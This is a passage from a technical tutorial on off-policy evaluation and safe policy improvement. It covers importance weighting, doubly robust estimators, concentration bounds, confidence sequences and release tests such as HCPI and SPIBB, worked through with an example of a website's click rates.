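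This simple average works only because the old policy treated all visitors alike. Suppose instead that half of the visitors are sport readers, who click on B with probability 0.08, and half are politics readers, who click with probability 0.02. If the old policy showed B to 18% of the sport readers and 2% of the politics readers, then nine in ten of the visitors who saw B were sport readers. The average click rate among all visitors who saw B is therefore 0.074, whereas always showing B would give a rate of 0.05.

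### Reweighting the log

The remedy is to use importance weights, as the reinforcement-learning algorithm COPTIMIST does for whole episodes. For a single logged action, the weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A sport reader who saw B gets a weight of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, and a politics reader who saw B gets 1/0.02, or 50. Visitors who saw A get a weight of zero, because the new policy would never have shown it to them. Inverse propensity weighting averages the weighted rewards over the whole log:

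$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_1(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Here $x_i$ describes the visitor, $a_i$ is the page she saw, $r_i$ is 1 if she clicked, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the old and new policies. The "propensity" is the old policy's probability of taking the logged action.

To see why this works, write $p(x)$ for the share of visitors of type $x$ and $\mu(x,a)$ for their click rate on page $a$. The expected weighted reward of one visit is

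$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mu(x,a)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi_1(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a).$$

The old policy's probabilities cancel, leaving the new policy's expected reward. The estimate is therefore unbiased, or right on average over many logs. In the example, sport readers contribute 0.04 and politics readers 0.01, which gives the correct total of 0.05. This requires no model of how visitors behave, but the company must record the probabilities that its system actually used. If the log lists 0.1 for an action that the system took with probability 0.12, that action's contribution is 20% too high.

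An estimate that is right on average can still be inaccurate in a single log. In the simpler case, every visitor sees B with probability 0.1. A weighted reward is 10 if the visitor saw B and clicked, which happens in 0.5% of visits, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $10^2\times0.005-0.05^2\approx0.50$, so the standard error of the average over 10,000 visits is about 0.007. If Zonlex had shown B to all 10,000 visitors, the standard error would be 0.002. The estimate from the log is less accurate because only about a tenth of the visitors saw B. If the old policy had shown B with probability 0.01, the standard error would be 0.022, almost half of the 5% click rate.

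### Actions missing from the log

The cancellation fails if the new policy can take an action that the old one never took. If Zonlex's old policy always showed A, every visit in the log would have a weight of zero, and B's estimated click rate would be zero whatever its true rate.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that when rewards are never negative, actions that the logging policy never takes can only lower the expected estimate. A lower confidence bound on reward therefore remains valid, though it may be too low to be useful. The same error is dangerous when estimating harm, because the estimate treats untried actions as harmless.

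Off-policy evaluation therefore reuses earlier exploration and can't replace it. Zonlex can evaluate page B only because about 1,000 visitors have already seen it. A company whose old policy always shows the same page to the same kind of visitor has to add some randomness before it can use its log to estimate how those visitors would respond to a different page.

### Trading bias against variance

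The plain estimate can give shares that don't add up to 1. If the old policy happened to show B to 1,030 visitors instead of 1,000, the estimated shares of visitors who would and wouldn't click on B would add up to 1.03. This barely affects the estimated click rate, because clicks are rare. But the estimated share who wouldn't click has a standard error of 0.029, four times that of the click rate, even though the two shares describe the same event.

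A self-normalised estimator fixes this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of visits:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the example, the self-normalised estimate is the click rate among visitors who saw B, and both shares have a standard error of 0.007. This estimate is somewhat biased in small samples. With a single logged visit, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the reward that the old policy got on that visit. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the estimate still approaches the true value as the log grows. For systems that rank lists of items, London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, found on synthetic data that self-normalisation controlled variance while adding very little bias.

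Self-normalisation can be misleading when the log is missing actions that the new policy takes. Suppose the new policy shows B half of the time and a new page C, which the old policy never showed, the other half. The plain estimate is 0.025, as if C earned nothing. The self-normalised estimate is 0.05, as if C did as well as B. If C does earn nothing, the self-normalised estimate is twice the true value. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here.

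Another option is to fit a model that predicts rewards and ask it how the new policy would do. Such predictions vary little from one log to another, but if the model has the wrong form they are biased, and Jiang and Li point out that nobody can generally measure this bias from the data. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi_1)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

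where $\hat r(x_i,a_i)$ is the predicted reward for the logged action and $\hat r(x_i,\pi_1)$ the predicted reward for the new policy's choice.

Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 0.04 for B. A visit with page A then counts for 0.04, a visit with B and no click for −0.36, and a visit with B and a click for 9.64. The average of these, given how often each occurs, is

$$0.9\times0.04+0.095\times(-0.36)+0.005\times9.64=0.05.$$

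The estimate is right on average even though the model was wrong, because a bad model affects only the variance as long as the recorded probabilities are correct. For the share of visitors who wouldn't click, a prediction of 0.96 cuts the standard error from 0.029 to 0.007. For the click rate itself, the prediction of 0.04 hardly helps, because most of the error comes from the randomness of the clicks. If the model had predicted a click rate of 0.5, the standard error would have doubled to 0.015.

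All of this assumes that the company chose the new policy and fitted the model without using the visits in the sum. If it did use them, a policy that looked good because it fit chance events in the log would look good again in the estimate.

### Weights over a sequence of actions

When a policy takes several actions in a row, the weights of the steps multiply, which can greatly increase the standard error. This is why COPTIMIST had to restrict its choice of policies.

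Suppose a site shows each user 20 ads. The old policy chooses between two types of ad with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first type with probability 0.9. Each ad of the first type multiplies the user's weight by 1.8, and each ad of the second type by 0.2. The largest possible weight is about 127,000, but only about one user in a million sees the 20 ads that produce it. The standard deviation of the weight is 141. Even if every user's total reward were 1, the plain estimate from 10,000 users would have a standard error of 1.4. If the new policy chose the first type with probability 0.6 instead, the standard error would be 0.011.

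Researchers call this exponential growth the "curse of horizon" (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020, *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*). Weighting each reward separately can reduce it. A click on the third ad can't depend on the tenth, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. Jiang and Li apply the doubly robust correction in the same way, with a model that predicts the remaining reward at each step. They prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased, but its variance can remain large even with a perfect model if the rewards or state changes are very random.

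For long sequences, an analyst can multiply the current action's weight by a single ratio, how often the new policy would visit the current state compared with the old one, instead of multiplying together the weights of every action. The logs don't show how often the new policy would visit each state, so the analyst has to estimate these ratios, which adds error. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier confidence intervals for such estimates assumed either that the logged steps were independent or that the influence of past states faded quickly. The width of one of these intervals shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times the data. Wang and colleagues' method considers every pattern of actions and next states within a certain distance of the logged one, and uses the lowest resulting value as the lower bound. It doesn't need the logged steps to be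 independent, but it requires a finite number of states.

### From an estimate to a lower bound

Suppose Zonlex will accept the new policy only if it earns at least 0.03 clicks per visitor. The estimate is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.007, and whether Zonlex accepts the policy depends on how the analyst computes the lower confidence bound.

The normal approximation assumes that the average follows a bell curve. Its one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, at 0.038. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the weighted rewards are independent and lie in a known range, here from 0 to 10. Its margin is 0.12, so its lower bound is negative and therefore useless. The empirical Bernstein inequality makes the same assumptions but also uses the observed variance $S^2$. With a range of $b$, its bound is

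$$\hat V-\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

In the example, the lower bound from the empirical Bernstein inequality is 0.05 − 0.019 − 0.009 = 0.022, so the new policy falls below the floor of 0.03, although it meets the floor under the normal approximation on the same data.

| One-sided 95% bound | Value after 10,000 visits | Visits needed to reach 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
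| Normal approximation | 0.038 | 3,400 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.022 | 16,700 |
| Hoeffding | −0.072 | 374,000 |

The table assumes that the observed averages and variances equal the true ones. The bounds in the lower rows need more data because they hold at every sample size and for every distribution within the range, including ones much less convenient than this one.

The range of the weighted rewards becomes a serious problem in long sequences. Thomas and colleagues simulated a car that has to climb a hill, a standard test in reinforcement learning, with 20 steps per run and total rewards scaled between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted reward was over a billion, but the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The empirical Bernstein lower bound was −129,703, and Hoeffding's was almost −6 million.

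Their solution is to cap the weighted rewards, in the following steps:

1. They set aside a twentieth of the data and use it to choose a cap $c$.
2. In the remaining data, they replace every weighted reward above $c$ with $c$.
3. They apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to the capped values, with $c$ in place of the range $b$.

Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The cap must come from separate data because the inequality requires a value fixed in advance. A high cap makes the last term of the formula large, and a low cap discards too much reward. In the car example, the best cap was around 100 and gave a bound of 0.154. A fourth method, Anderson's inequality, gave a bound of 0.055. It depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it applies only if all the data come from a single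 policy. Capping wouldn't help Zonlex, because every weighted reward there is either 0 or 10.

Thomas and colleagues also tested their bound on an advertising problem, using a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. Over 20 ads, the old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086. With records of two million simulated users, the capped bound reached 0.077, enough to show an improvement with 95% confidence. With five million it reached 0.0803. If clicks are roughly independent, an empirical Bernstein bound would need only about 33,000 users who had seen the new policy to show an improvement. Working from the log took some 60 times as much data, but it exposed nobody to a policy that might have been worse. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect two million records within weeks, but a small company could need years.

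### Bounds that rely on approximations

Analysts often can't collect that much data, and in practice they usually replace strict bounds with approximate ones, as Jiang and Li observe. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh consider two of these. Student's t-test uses the normal approximation with a slightly larger margin, because the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation. The BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement, averages each one and takes a low percentile of these averages as the bound, after adjusting the percentile for bias and skew. It doesn't assume a bell curve, but it relies on the sample resembling the population. Thomas and colleagues call a method "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind.

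The bounds were compared on a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail and was chosen to resemble weighted rewards. Each of 100,000 trials computed 95% lower bounds on the mean from samples of 20 to 2,000 values and checked whether the bounds exceeded the true mean. The bound from the capped inequality never did. The t-test bound was too high in fewer than 5% of trials for small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% at all sample sizes.

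This comparison favours the approximate bounds because the distribution was fairly mild, with a standard deviation 0.7 times its mean. The weights in the 20-ad example have a standard deviation 141 times their mean. Still, a long right tail tends to make the t-test's lower bound conservative, because a rare large value that raises the average also raises the estimated standard deviation.

For an upper bound on harm, the tail has the opposite effect. Suppose page B upsets 1% of the people who see it and the old policy showed it with probability 0.01. Of 10,000 visitors, about 100 saw B. On average one of them was upset, but there is a 37% chance that none was. In that case the log contains no harm, so the t-test and the bootstrap both put the upper bound on harm at zero. These bounds should fail at most 5% of the time, but they fail at least 37% of the time. Capping doesn't help, because it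 lowers the estimated harm.

The safer method is to compute a lower bound on the share of people who would *not* be upset and subtract it from one. The large weights then belong to people who are in the log. In the example, a normal bound computed this way puts the harm at no more than about 17%. This is far above the true rate of 1% because 100 visitors provide little evidence. If the old policy had never shown B, the log would contain no evidence about it, and the bound on harm would correctly be 100%.

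The same weights can also estimate the share of users whose reward would fall below a given level under a new policy. An analyst replaces each reward with 1 if it is below that level and 0 otherwise, then takes the weighted average. Niekum, da Silva and colleagues use this kind of estimate to bound the variance, median and other quantiles of the reward. An operator could therefore set a floor for the worst-off tenth of users instead of for the average, although estimating extreme quantiles requires larger logs because they depend on fewer observations.

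### Checking the data as they arrive

All the bounds so far assume that the analyst fixed the sample size in advance. In practice she may find after 10,000 visits that the result is inconclusive, and collect 10,000 more. If she computes a 95% normal bound both times, there is about an 8% chance that at least one is too high. If she keeps checking as the data come in and stops when she likes the answer, the error rate keeps growing. With unlimited checking, a bound set 1.645 standard errors below the estimate is certain to be too high at some point.

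A confidence sequence gives a lower bound $L_t$ after every round $t$, and the probability that *any* of these bounds is too high is at most δ. So the analyst can check the bounds as often as she likes and stop whenever she wants. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds such sequences for off-policy evaluation, extending earlier work by Karampatziakis and colleagues.

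Their main method works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the new policy's value is $v$. After $t$ rounds, her wealth is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(w_i r_i-v)\big).$$

She must choose the stake $\lambda_i$ before she sees the result of round $i$, and keep it small enough that she can't go into debt. If the claim is true, $w_i r_i$ equals $v$ on average, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 5% chance of *ever* turning one dollar into twenty. The analyst can therefore reject $v$ once her wealth reaches 20. Her 95% lower bound is the lowest value that she can't reject.

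Suppose the gambler tests whether Zonlex's new policy earns more than 0.03, using a stake of 0.05 in every round. Each click on B multiplies her wealth by about 1.5, and every other visit multiplies it by 0.9985. After 10,000 visits with 50 clicks on B, she has about 198 dollars, well over 20, so the analyst can reject 0.03. The lower bound is 0.035, which is close to the normal bound of 0.038 and well above the empirical Bernstein bound of 0.022, yet it holds at every round and doesn't assume a bell curve. If the clicks had arrived evenly, her wealth would have passed 20 after about 5,700 visits, and the analyst could have stopped then.

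The stake of 0.05 suits this example. With a stake of 0.01 the gambler would have ended with 6 dollars, and with 0.2 she would have lost almost everything. In either case the analyst couldn't have rejected 0.03. A bad stake weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a rule that adjusts the stakes to the variance observed so far.

There is also a doubly robust version, in which a model predicts the rewards and the analyst limits how much its predictions can count in rounds with large weights. A looser limit widens the bounds at the start of the run but tightens them later if the predictions are good.

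Waudby-Smith and colleagues' bounds don't require the analyst to know the largest possible weight. Their paper describes a trial that gives a new treatment to one in five of most patients but only one in a thousand of a small high-risk group. Most of the weights for the new treatment are 5, but a few are 1,000. The width of their bounds depends on how much the weighted rewards vary, whereas a bound from Hoeffding's inequality would be as wide as if every patient's weight could be 1,000.

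### Logs from a learner that keeps changing

Averages from an online learner's log can also be biased, because the learner's choices depend on earlier results. Suppose a learner shows a headline to one visitor, drops it for good if she doesn't click, and otherwise shows it to thousands more. If the true click rate is 0.5, the recorded average is 0 in half of all runs and close to 0.5 in the rest, so it averages about 0.25 over many runs. Ordinary averages from such logs tend to be too low because the learner stops collecting data on an option after unlucky early results, so later results can't correct the average.

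Importance weights remove this bias if the analyst divides by the probability that the learner used in that round. The expected weighted reward, given the earlier rounds, then equals the new policy's value, however the learner arrived at its probabilities. The rounds still aren't independent, so the Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities don't apply in their usual form, but the betting argument does because it only needs each bet to be fair given the past. Waudby-Smith and colleagues can therefore evaluate one policy while a learner is still running another, and an operator could switch once the new policy's lower bound is high enough. When the new policy's value changes over time, an extension of their method tracks its average value so far.

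But the learner must give every relevant action some chance in every round. In the headline example it doesn't, because it never shows a dropped headline again. Thompson sampling meets the condition, as long as someone can compute the probabilities it used. UCB algorithms don't, because past data fully determine each choice, so the logs of Conservative UCB and CLUCB can't be used. An operator who wants to use one of these learners for safety and its log for evaluation has to add random choices with known probabilities, and each one has to fit within the exploration budget.

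### How estimates compare with live tests

The best check on an offline estimate is to run the new policy and compare the results. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) compared several estimators with the business results of live A/B tests at the advertising company Criteo. They found that neither capped nor self-normalised weighting gave a satisfactory trade-off between bias and variance in personalised product recommendation. They developed an estimator that models the bias from capping instead of assuming the worst case.

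Comparisons of off-policy estimates with live results measure how closely the estimates follow those results across a set of tests. An estimator can do well on them, and be useful for ranking candidates, even if the true values of policies fall below its 95% lower bounds much more often than 5% of the time. A safety guarantee depends on that failure rate, and measuring it would take many live tests of policies whose lower bounds the company had computed beforehand.

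Companies mostly use offline estimates to decide what to test live. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual process as a funnel, in which offline estimates, which need few resources, remove most candidates and only the rest are tested on real users. The paper tries to improve the first stage by using a language model to predict which of two lists of recommendations a user would prefer, based on the items that user liked before. This method can cover lists that no user has seen, but its predictions lack the unbiasedness that logged probabilities provide.

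Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) show in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that an A/B test can pick the wrong policy more often than offline evaluation, even though offline estimates of each policy are much less accurate. The offline estimates of two policies use the same logged data, so their errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel in the comparison. Suppose each offline estimate has a standard error of 0.004 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the estimates then has a standard error of 0.0018. An A/B test uses separate groups of visitors, so its errors are independent. If its standard error is 0.002 for each policy, the difference has a standard error of 0.0028.

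This advantage doesn't extend to a fixed floor. If both estimates are too high by the same amount, the comparison is still correct, but both policies may fall below the floor.

Konishi and colleagues use their finding to improve live tests by applying offline methods within them. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) takes a similar approach, using importance weights to exploit the overlap between the tested policies. If two policies would show most visitors the same page, results from one group also help evaluate the other policy. A more efficient test needs fewer visitors, so it exposes fewer people to the worse policy.

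### Filling gaps with synthetic data

When the log has few examples of what the new policy would do, an analyst can train a generative model on it to produce synthetic records. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) mixed such records with real ones, computed ordinary importance-weighted estimates and put 95% confidence intervals around them. They tested this on an inventory problem, a simulated robot, a simulation of sepsis treatment, and hospital records of patients who received potassium. The intervals missed the true value in all four cases. In the sepsis simulation, the interval was only 0.008 wide because the analyst had added a large amount of synthetic data, but all of it shared the model's errors.

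Their method DR-PPI uses the synthetic data as the doubly robust estimator uses predictions:

1. It trains a generative model on half of the real records.
2. It uses the model to simulate the new policy and averages the simulated rewards.
3. For each record in the other half, it subtracts the model's average reward from the same starting point from the importance-weighted real reward. The average of these differences estimates the model's error, and DR-PPI adds it to the simulated average.
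4. It swaps the two halves, repeats the process and averages the two results.

If the model is wrong, the correction becomes larger and more variable, and the interval widens. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of trials, with 25 trials for the robot and 50 for each of the other problems. With so few trials, these figures could easily be off by several percentage points.

The gain in precision was small. Compared with a bootstrap on the real data alone, DR-PPI's intervals were 3% narrower for the inventory problem and 20% narrower for sepsis, but 4% wider for the robot and 9% wider for the hospital records. The hospital records interval was 1.19 wide around a true value of 0.746, so it could hardly support a decision about treatment. For the robot and the hospital records, the ordinary doubly robust estimator's model of future rewards was so inaccurate that its intervals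 were more than $10^{21}$ wide.

A second method, CP-Gen, estimates how the new policy would do for patients who start in a particular condition. Its interval for the hospital records was 0.13 wide, compared with 1.00 for an earlier method that used only real data. In repeated trials, its intervals contained the true value slightly less often than the stated 95% for three of the four problems, with a low of 92%.

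DR-PPI's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Mandyam and colleagues cap the largest weights to keep the intervals from becoming extremely wide, which adds a bias that their proofs don't cover. They also tested what happens when the analyst doesn't know the old policy exactly. In the inventory problem, the old policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. When the analyst's probabilities were too high by 0.01 for five of the actions and too low by 0.01 for another five, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value in 90% of trials instead of 96%. With errors of 0.02, this fell to 82%.

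## Safe policy improvement and the release test

After estimating how an update would perform, a company must decide whether to release it. In safe policy improvement, it bases this decision on a safety test, which compares a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance with a floor the company chose in advance.

Thomas and colleagues built their off-policy bounds into a complete procedure of this kind, called High Confidence Policy Improvement, or HCPI. The operator supplies a log, a floor and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then does the following:

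1. It puts one-fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to search for a single candidate policy.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set, using importance weights.
4. If the bound is at or above the floor, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The search takes the coming test into account. For each policy it considers, the algorithm uses the training data to predict the lower bound the policy would get on a test set of the actual size. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. When a policy's large estimated gain comes from actions that are rare in the log, the estimate has a wide margin of error, so the search may pick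 a policy with a smaller gain and more data behind it.

With little training data, the search tends to find a policy that fits chance events and then fails the test. A second version of HCPI reduces this problem by mixing the new policy with the old one. If the mixing weight is 0.5 and the old policy chooses an action with probability 0.4, the mixture chooses it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm selects the weight by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a policy to part of the training data and checks it on the rest.

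The guarantee holds even if the search is poor, because every candidate has to pass the test. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would be safe, so a useful method also has to find real improvements reasonably often.

### Why the test needs its own data

Suppose Zonlex tests 20 new pages that are all just below the floor, with δ = 0.05. Each page has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one page passes is up to $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If all the tests use the same data, the errors are usually correlated and the chance may be lower, but the only limit that holds in general is 20 × 0.05, or 100%. A policy search compares far more than 20 policies and favours those that score well by chance on the data.

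HCPI avoids this because it chooses the candidate before using the test set, so there is only one opportunity for error. Computing the margin from four-fifths of the data instead of all of it makes the margin only about 12% wider.

A bigger drawback is that a fifth of the data may be too little to pick a good candidate. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests several candidates and corrects for the extra chances of error. It studies threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff, for example by showing an ad to all users with a predicted click rate above 3%.

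The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each test gets a failure probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05. Under the normal approximation, this raises the margin from 1.645 to 2.576 standard errors and multiplies the data needed by about 2.5. But two neighbouring cutoffs treat almost everyone the same way, so their estimates rise and fall together, and testing both adds little risk of error. Cho and colleagues simulate these correlations to find a smaller margin that still keeps the total error at δ. If all ten estimates were perfectly correlated, the margin would stay at 1.645.

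In one experiment, Cho and colleagues resampled records from a French trial of job-search counselling with 33,797 unemployed people. The score was age, and the outcome was whether the person found work within six months. At δ = 0.05, their methods found a passing policy about 50% more often than HCPI with a t-test, and more than twice as often in two synthetic problems. HCPI with its strict bound never found one, although at least half of the candidates were better than the baseline. Much of the gain came from a more precise, doubly robust estimate, since a version of their method with only one candidate also achieved it. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas the strict HCPI bound holds at any sample size.

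### How many releases are mistakes

The failure probability δ limits the chance that a candidate below the floor passes, but not the share of released policies that are below the floor. That share also depends on the quality of the candidates. Suppose a company tests 100 candidates, of which 90 are just below the floor and ten are well above it. At δ = 0.05, about 4.5 of the bad candidates pass on average. If each good candidate has a 50% chance of passing, about five of them pass, so nearly half of the released policies are below the floor.

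Most of these mistakes are small, because the 5% applies only to candidates right at the floor. Under the normal approximation, a candidate whose true value lies one margin below the floor passes about once in 2,000 tests.

### HCPI in simulations

Thomas and colleagues tested HCPI on three problems, with δ = 0.05 and the floor set to the initial policy's estimated performance. In the first, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and loses a point for each step. The second is the hill-climbing car from the previous section. In the third, an agent chooses ads for website visitors, with data from a large company.

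The car experiment began with a single release test on logs of different sizes. With 50 episodes, the strict bound never allowed a change. With 900 it did, and mixing the candidate with the old policy reduced the number needed to 400. With 5,000 episodes, HCPI reached an optimal policy whether it used the strict bound, the t-test or the bootstrap.

The algorithm then released policies repeatedly, collecting new data with each one. The runs covered up to 1,400 episodes for the grid, 900 for the car and 3,000 for the ads. The strict bound needed the most data in each problem, while the bootstrap could certify an improvement after as few as 50 episodes. With 200 car episodes and an approximate bound, repeated releases gave an average score between 0.7 and 0.86 out of 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single release. Repeated releases help because a better policy takes good actions more often,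 which produces the data needed to certify even better policies.

The advertising example in the previous section needed two million records to certify an improvement, but the experiments here needed at most a few thousand. This is probably partly because HCPI could search for a large improvement, whereas the advertising example tested one given policy that was only 12% better than the old one.

HCPI approved no policies below the floor in the grid and advertising problems, and its error rate in the car problem was below 0.6%. But the advertising result comes from only ten runs, which is consistent with an error rate as high as 26% per run.

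### Error over repeated releases

Daedalus, the repeated version of HCPI, keeps a list of approved policies that starts with the initial policy. It runs whichever listed policy has the best estimated performance, collects a batch of data, splits the batch as before and tests a new candidate. The candidate joins the list if it passes the test and looks better than every policy already there.

Each test approves a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. The original paper bounded the probability of at least one such error over $k$ tests by 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$. With δ = 0.05, the original bound was 10% for any number of tests. The corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 tests and guarantees nothing from then on. Tests that reject a candidate also count towards the 20. Advertisers often retrain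 their policies every day, so they would reach this point in less than three weeks.

Thomas notes that the corrected limit may be too pessimistic. He leaves open whether the chance of an error is at most $1-(1-\delta)^k$, because the tests share training data and so aren't independent. This smaller limit holds if every test uses only new test data, since each test then has at most a $\delta$ chance of error regardless of earlier results. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is still 64% after 20 tests and over 99% after 100.

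The experiments above used Daedalus2, a variant that keeps old test data and adds to it. This makes the tests more powerful, but the old data influenced which policies the algorithm ran and which candidates it considered later, so tests of those candidates are no longer unbiased. The proof covers Daedalus2 only until it first changes policy. Thomas and colleagues recommend it anyway, because they expect the bias to be small compared with how conservative the strict bound is.

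To limit the total error for the whole life of the system, an operator can make each test stricter than the last. One schedule gives test $k$ the failure probability

$$\delta_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right).$$

The first $n$ of these add up to $\delta\,(1-1/(n+1))$, which is always less than δ. The table applies the schedule with δ = 0.05 to the Zonlex example from the previous section, under the same assumptions. In that example, the new page earns 0.05 and the floor is 0.03.

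| Test | Failure probability | Test visits needed, normal approximation | Test visits needed, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test | 0.05 | 3,400 | 16,700 |
| 1st in the schedule | 0.025 | 4,800 | 19,800 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 13,700 | 37,900 |
| 20th | 0.00012 | 16,800 | 44,000 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 24,300 | 58,300 |

With the empirical Bernstein bound, the first 20 tests take about 730,000 visits in total, compared with 333,000 if every test used 0.05. The normal approximation appears to need fewer visits, but it is least reliable for such small probabilities because they depend on the extreme tail of the distribution.

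If the operator knows there will be 20 tests, she can give each a failure probability of 0.0025. With the empirical Bernstein bound, each test then takes about 30,200 visits, and all 20 take about 604,000. Confidence sequences don't remove the need for extra visits, because every new candidate still needs its own share of δ.

### A fixed floor or a rising one

Thomas and colleagues keep the floor at the initial policy's estimated performance. This protects users from ending up worse off than before learning began, but not from losing later improvements. Suppose the initial page earns 0.03 and the current one earns 0.06. A candidate that earns 0.04 is above the floor and will pass with enough data. Daedalus would normally reject it because its estimated performance is lower than the current page's, but that comparison doesn't bound the error in the estimates.

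Raising the floor to 0.06 rules out this step backwards but slows progress. A candidate that earns 0.07 is 0.04 above the old floor but only 0.01 above the new one. The data needed grow with the inverse square of the gap, so certifying the candidate takes about 16 times as many visits.

A floor set relative to the current policy can also fall. If each release may perform up to 10% worse than the one before, five releases can leave users with 59% of the original performance. A fixed floor prevents these permitted losses from accumulating.

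Raising the floor also makes errors in estimating it matter more. Cho and colleagues point out that HCPI treats the floor as a known number, even though the operator usually has to estimate the baseline's performance. If the estimates for the candidate and the baseline have independent errors of the same size, and the candidate is very slightly worse, a test with a nominal failure probability of 5% approves it about 12% of the time, because the estimated floor may be too low. The operator can correct this by estimating the difference in performance between the two policies and computing the lower bound on that difference. If both estimates use the same log, their errors also partly cancel.

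### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

HCPI accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, an algorithm that changes the policy only where the log contains enough data. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the log in each state. If an action appears fewer than $m$ times, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking it. The rest of the probability goes to the action that looks best among those with enough data.

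Suppose that in some state the baseline chooses four actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the log contains them 500, 300, 8 and 2 times. With $m$ = 10, the last two actions keep their probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. The remaining 0.8 goes to whichever of the first two has done better.

A variant lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rare action but never raise it. In the example, the new policy could move all the probability to one of the first two actions if the rare ones looked worse. This variant has no safety proof, but it did better in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. They warn that it may be less suitable for repeated releases, because an action the new policy drops disappears from future logs.

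The proof for the first version shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\log\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}-\text{predicted gain}.$$

Here $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. (The theorem as printed has the logarithm outside the square root, but the paper's formula for the amount of data needed puts it inside.)

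This bound is far too loose to be useful in practice. One of the experiments has 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. With δ = 0.05 and $m$ = 20, the first term is 128, so the theorem allows a loss of more than a hundred times the largest possible reward. For this term to fall to 0.1, each action that the algorithm may change would have to appear about 33 million times in each state.

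The case for SPIBB therefore rests on its experiments. In the grid experiment, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid on which a quarter of its moves go in the wrong direction. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs and measured the average score in the worst 1% of runs. Standard learning from logs improved the average over all runs but sometimes produced terrible policies, even with large logs, because an action that appeared once or twice could look good by luck. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, except for slight shortfalls in the first version when both the log and $m$ were small. HCPI was nearly as safe but improved less. However, Laroche and colleagues ran HCPI with δ = 0.9, the setting that performed best in their search, so the comparison doesn't test it at a failure probability suitable for safety.

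SPIBB also works with neural networks if a measure of similarity between states replaces the exact counts. In a simulated helicopter task with logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, it improved on the baseline even in the worst tenth of runs when $m$ was at least 8. The same network without SPIBB's rule did much worse than the baseline.

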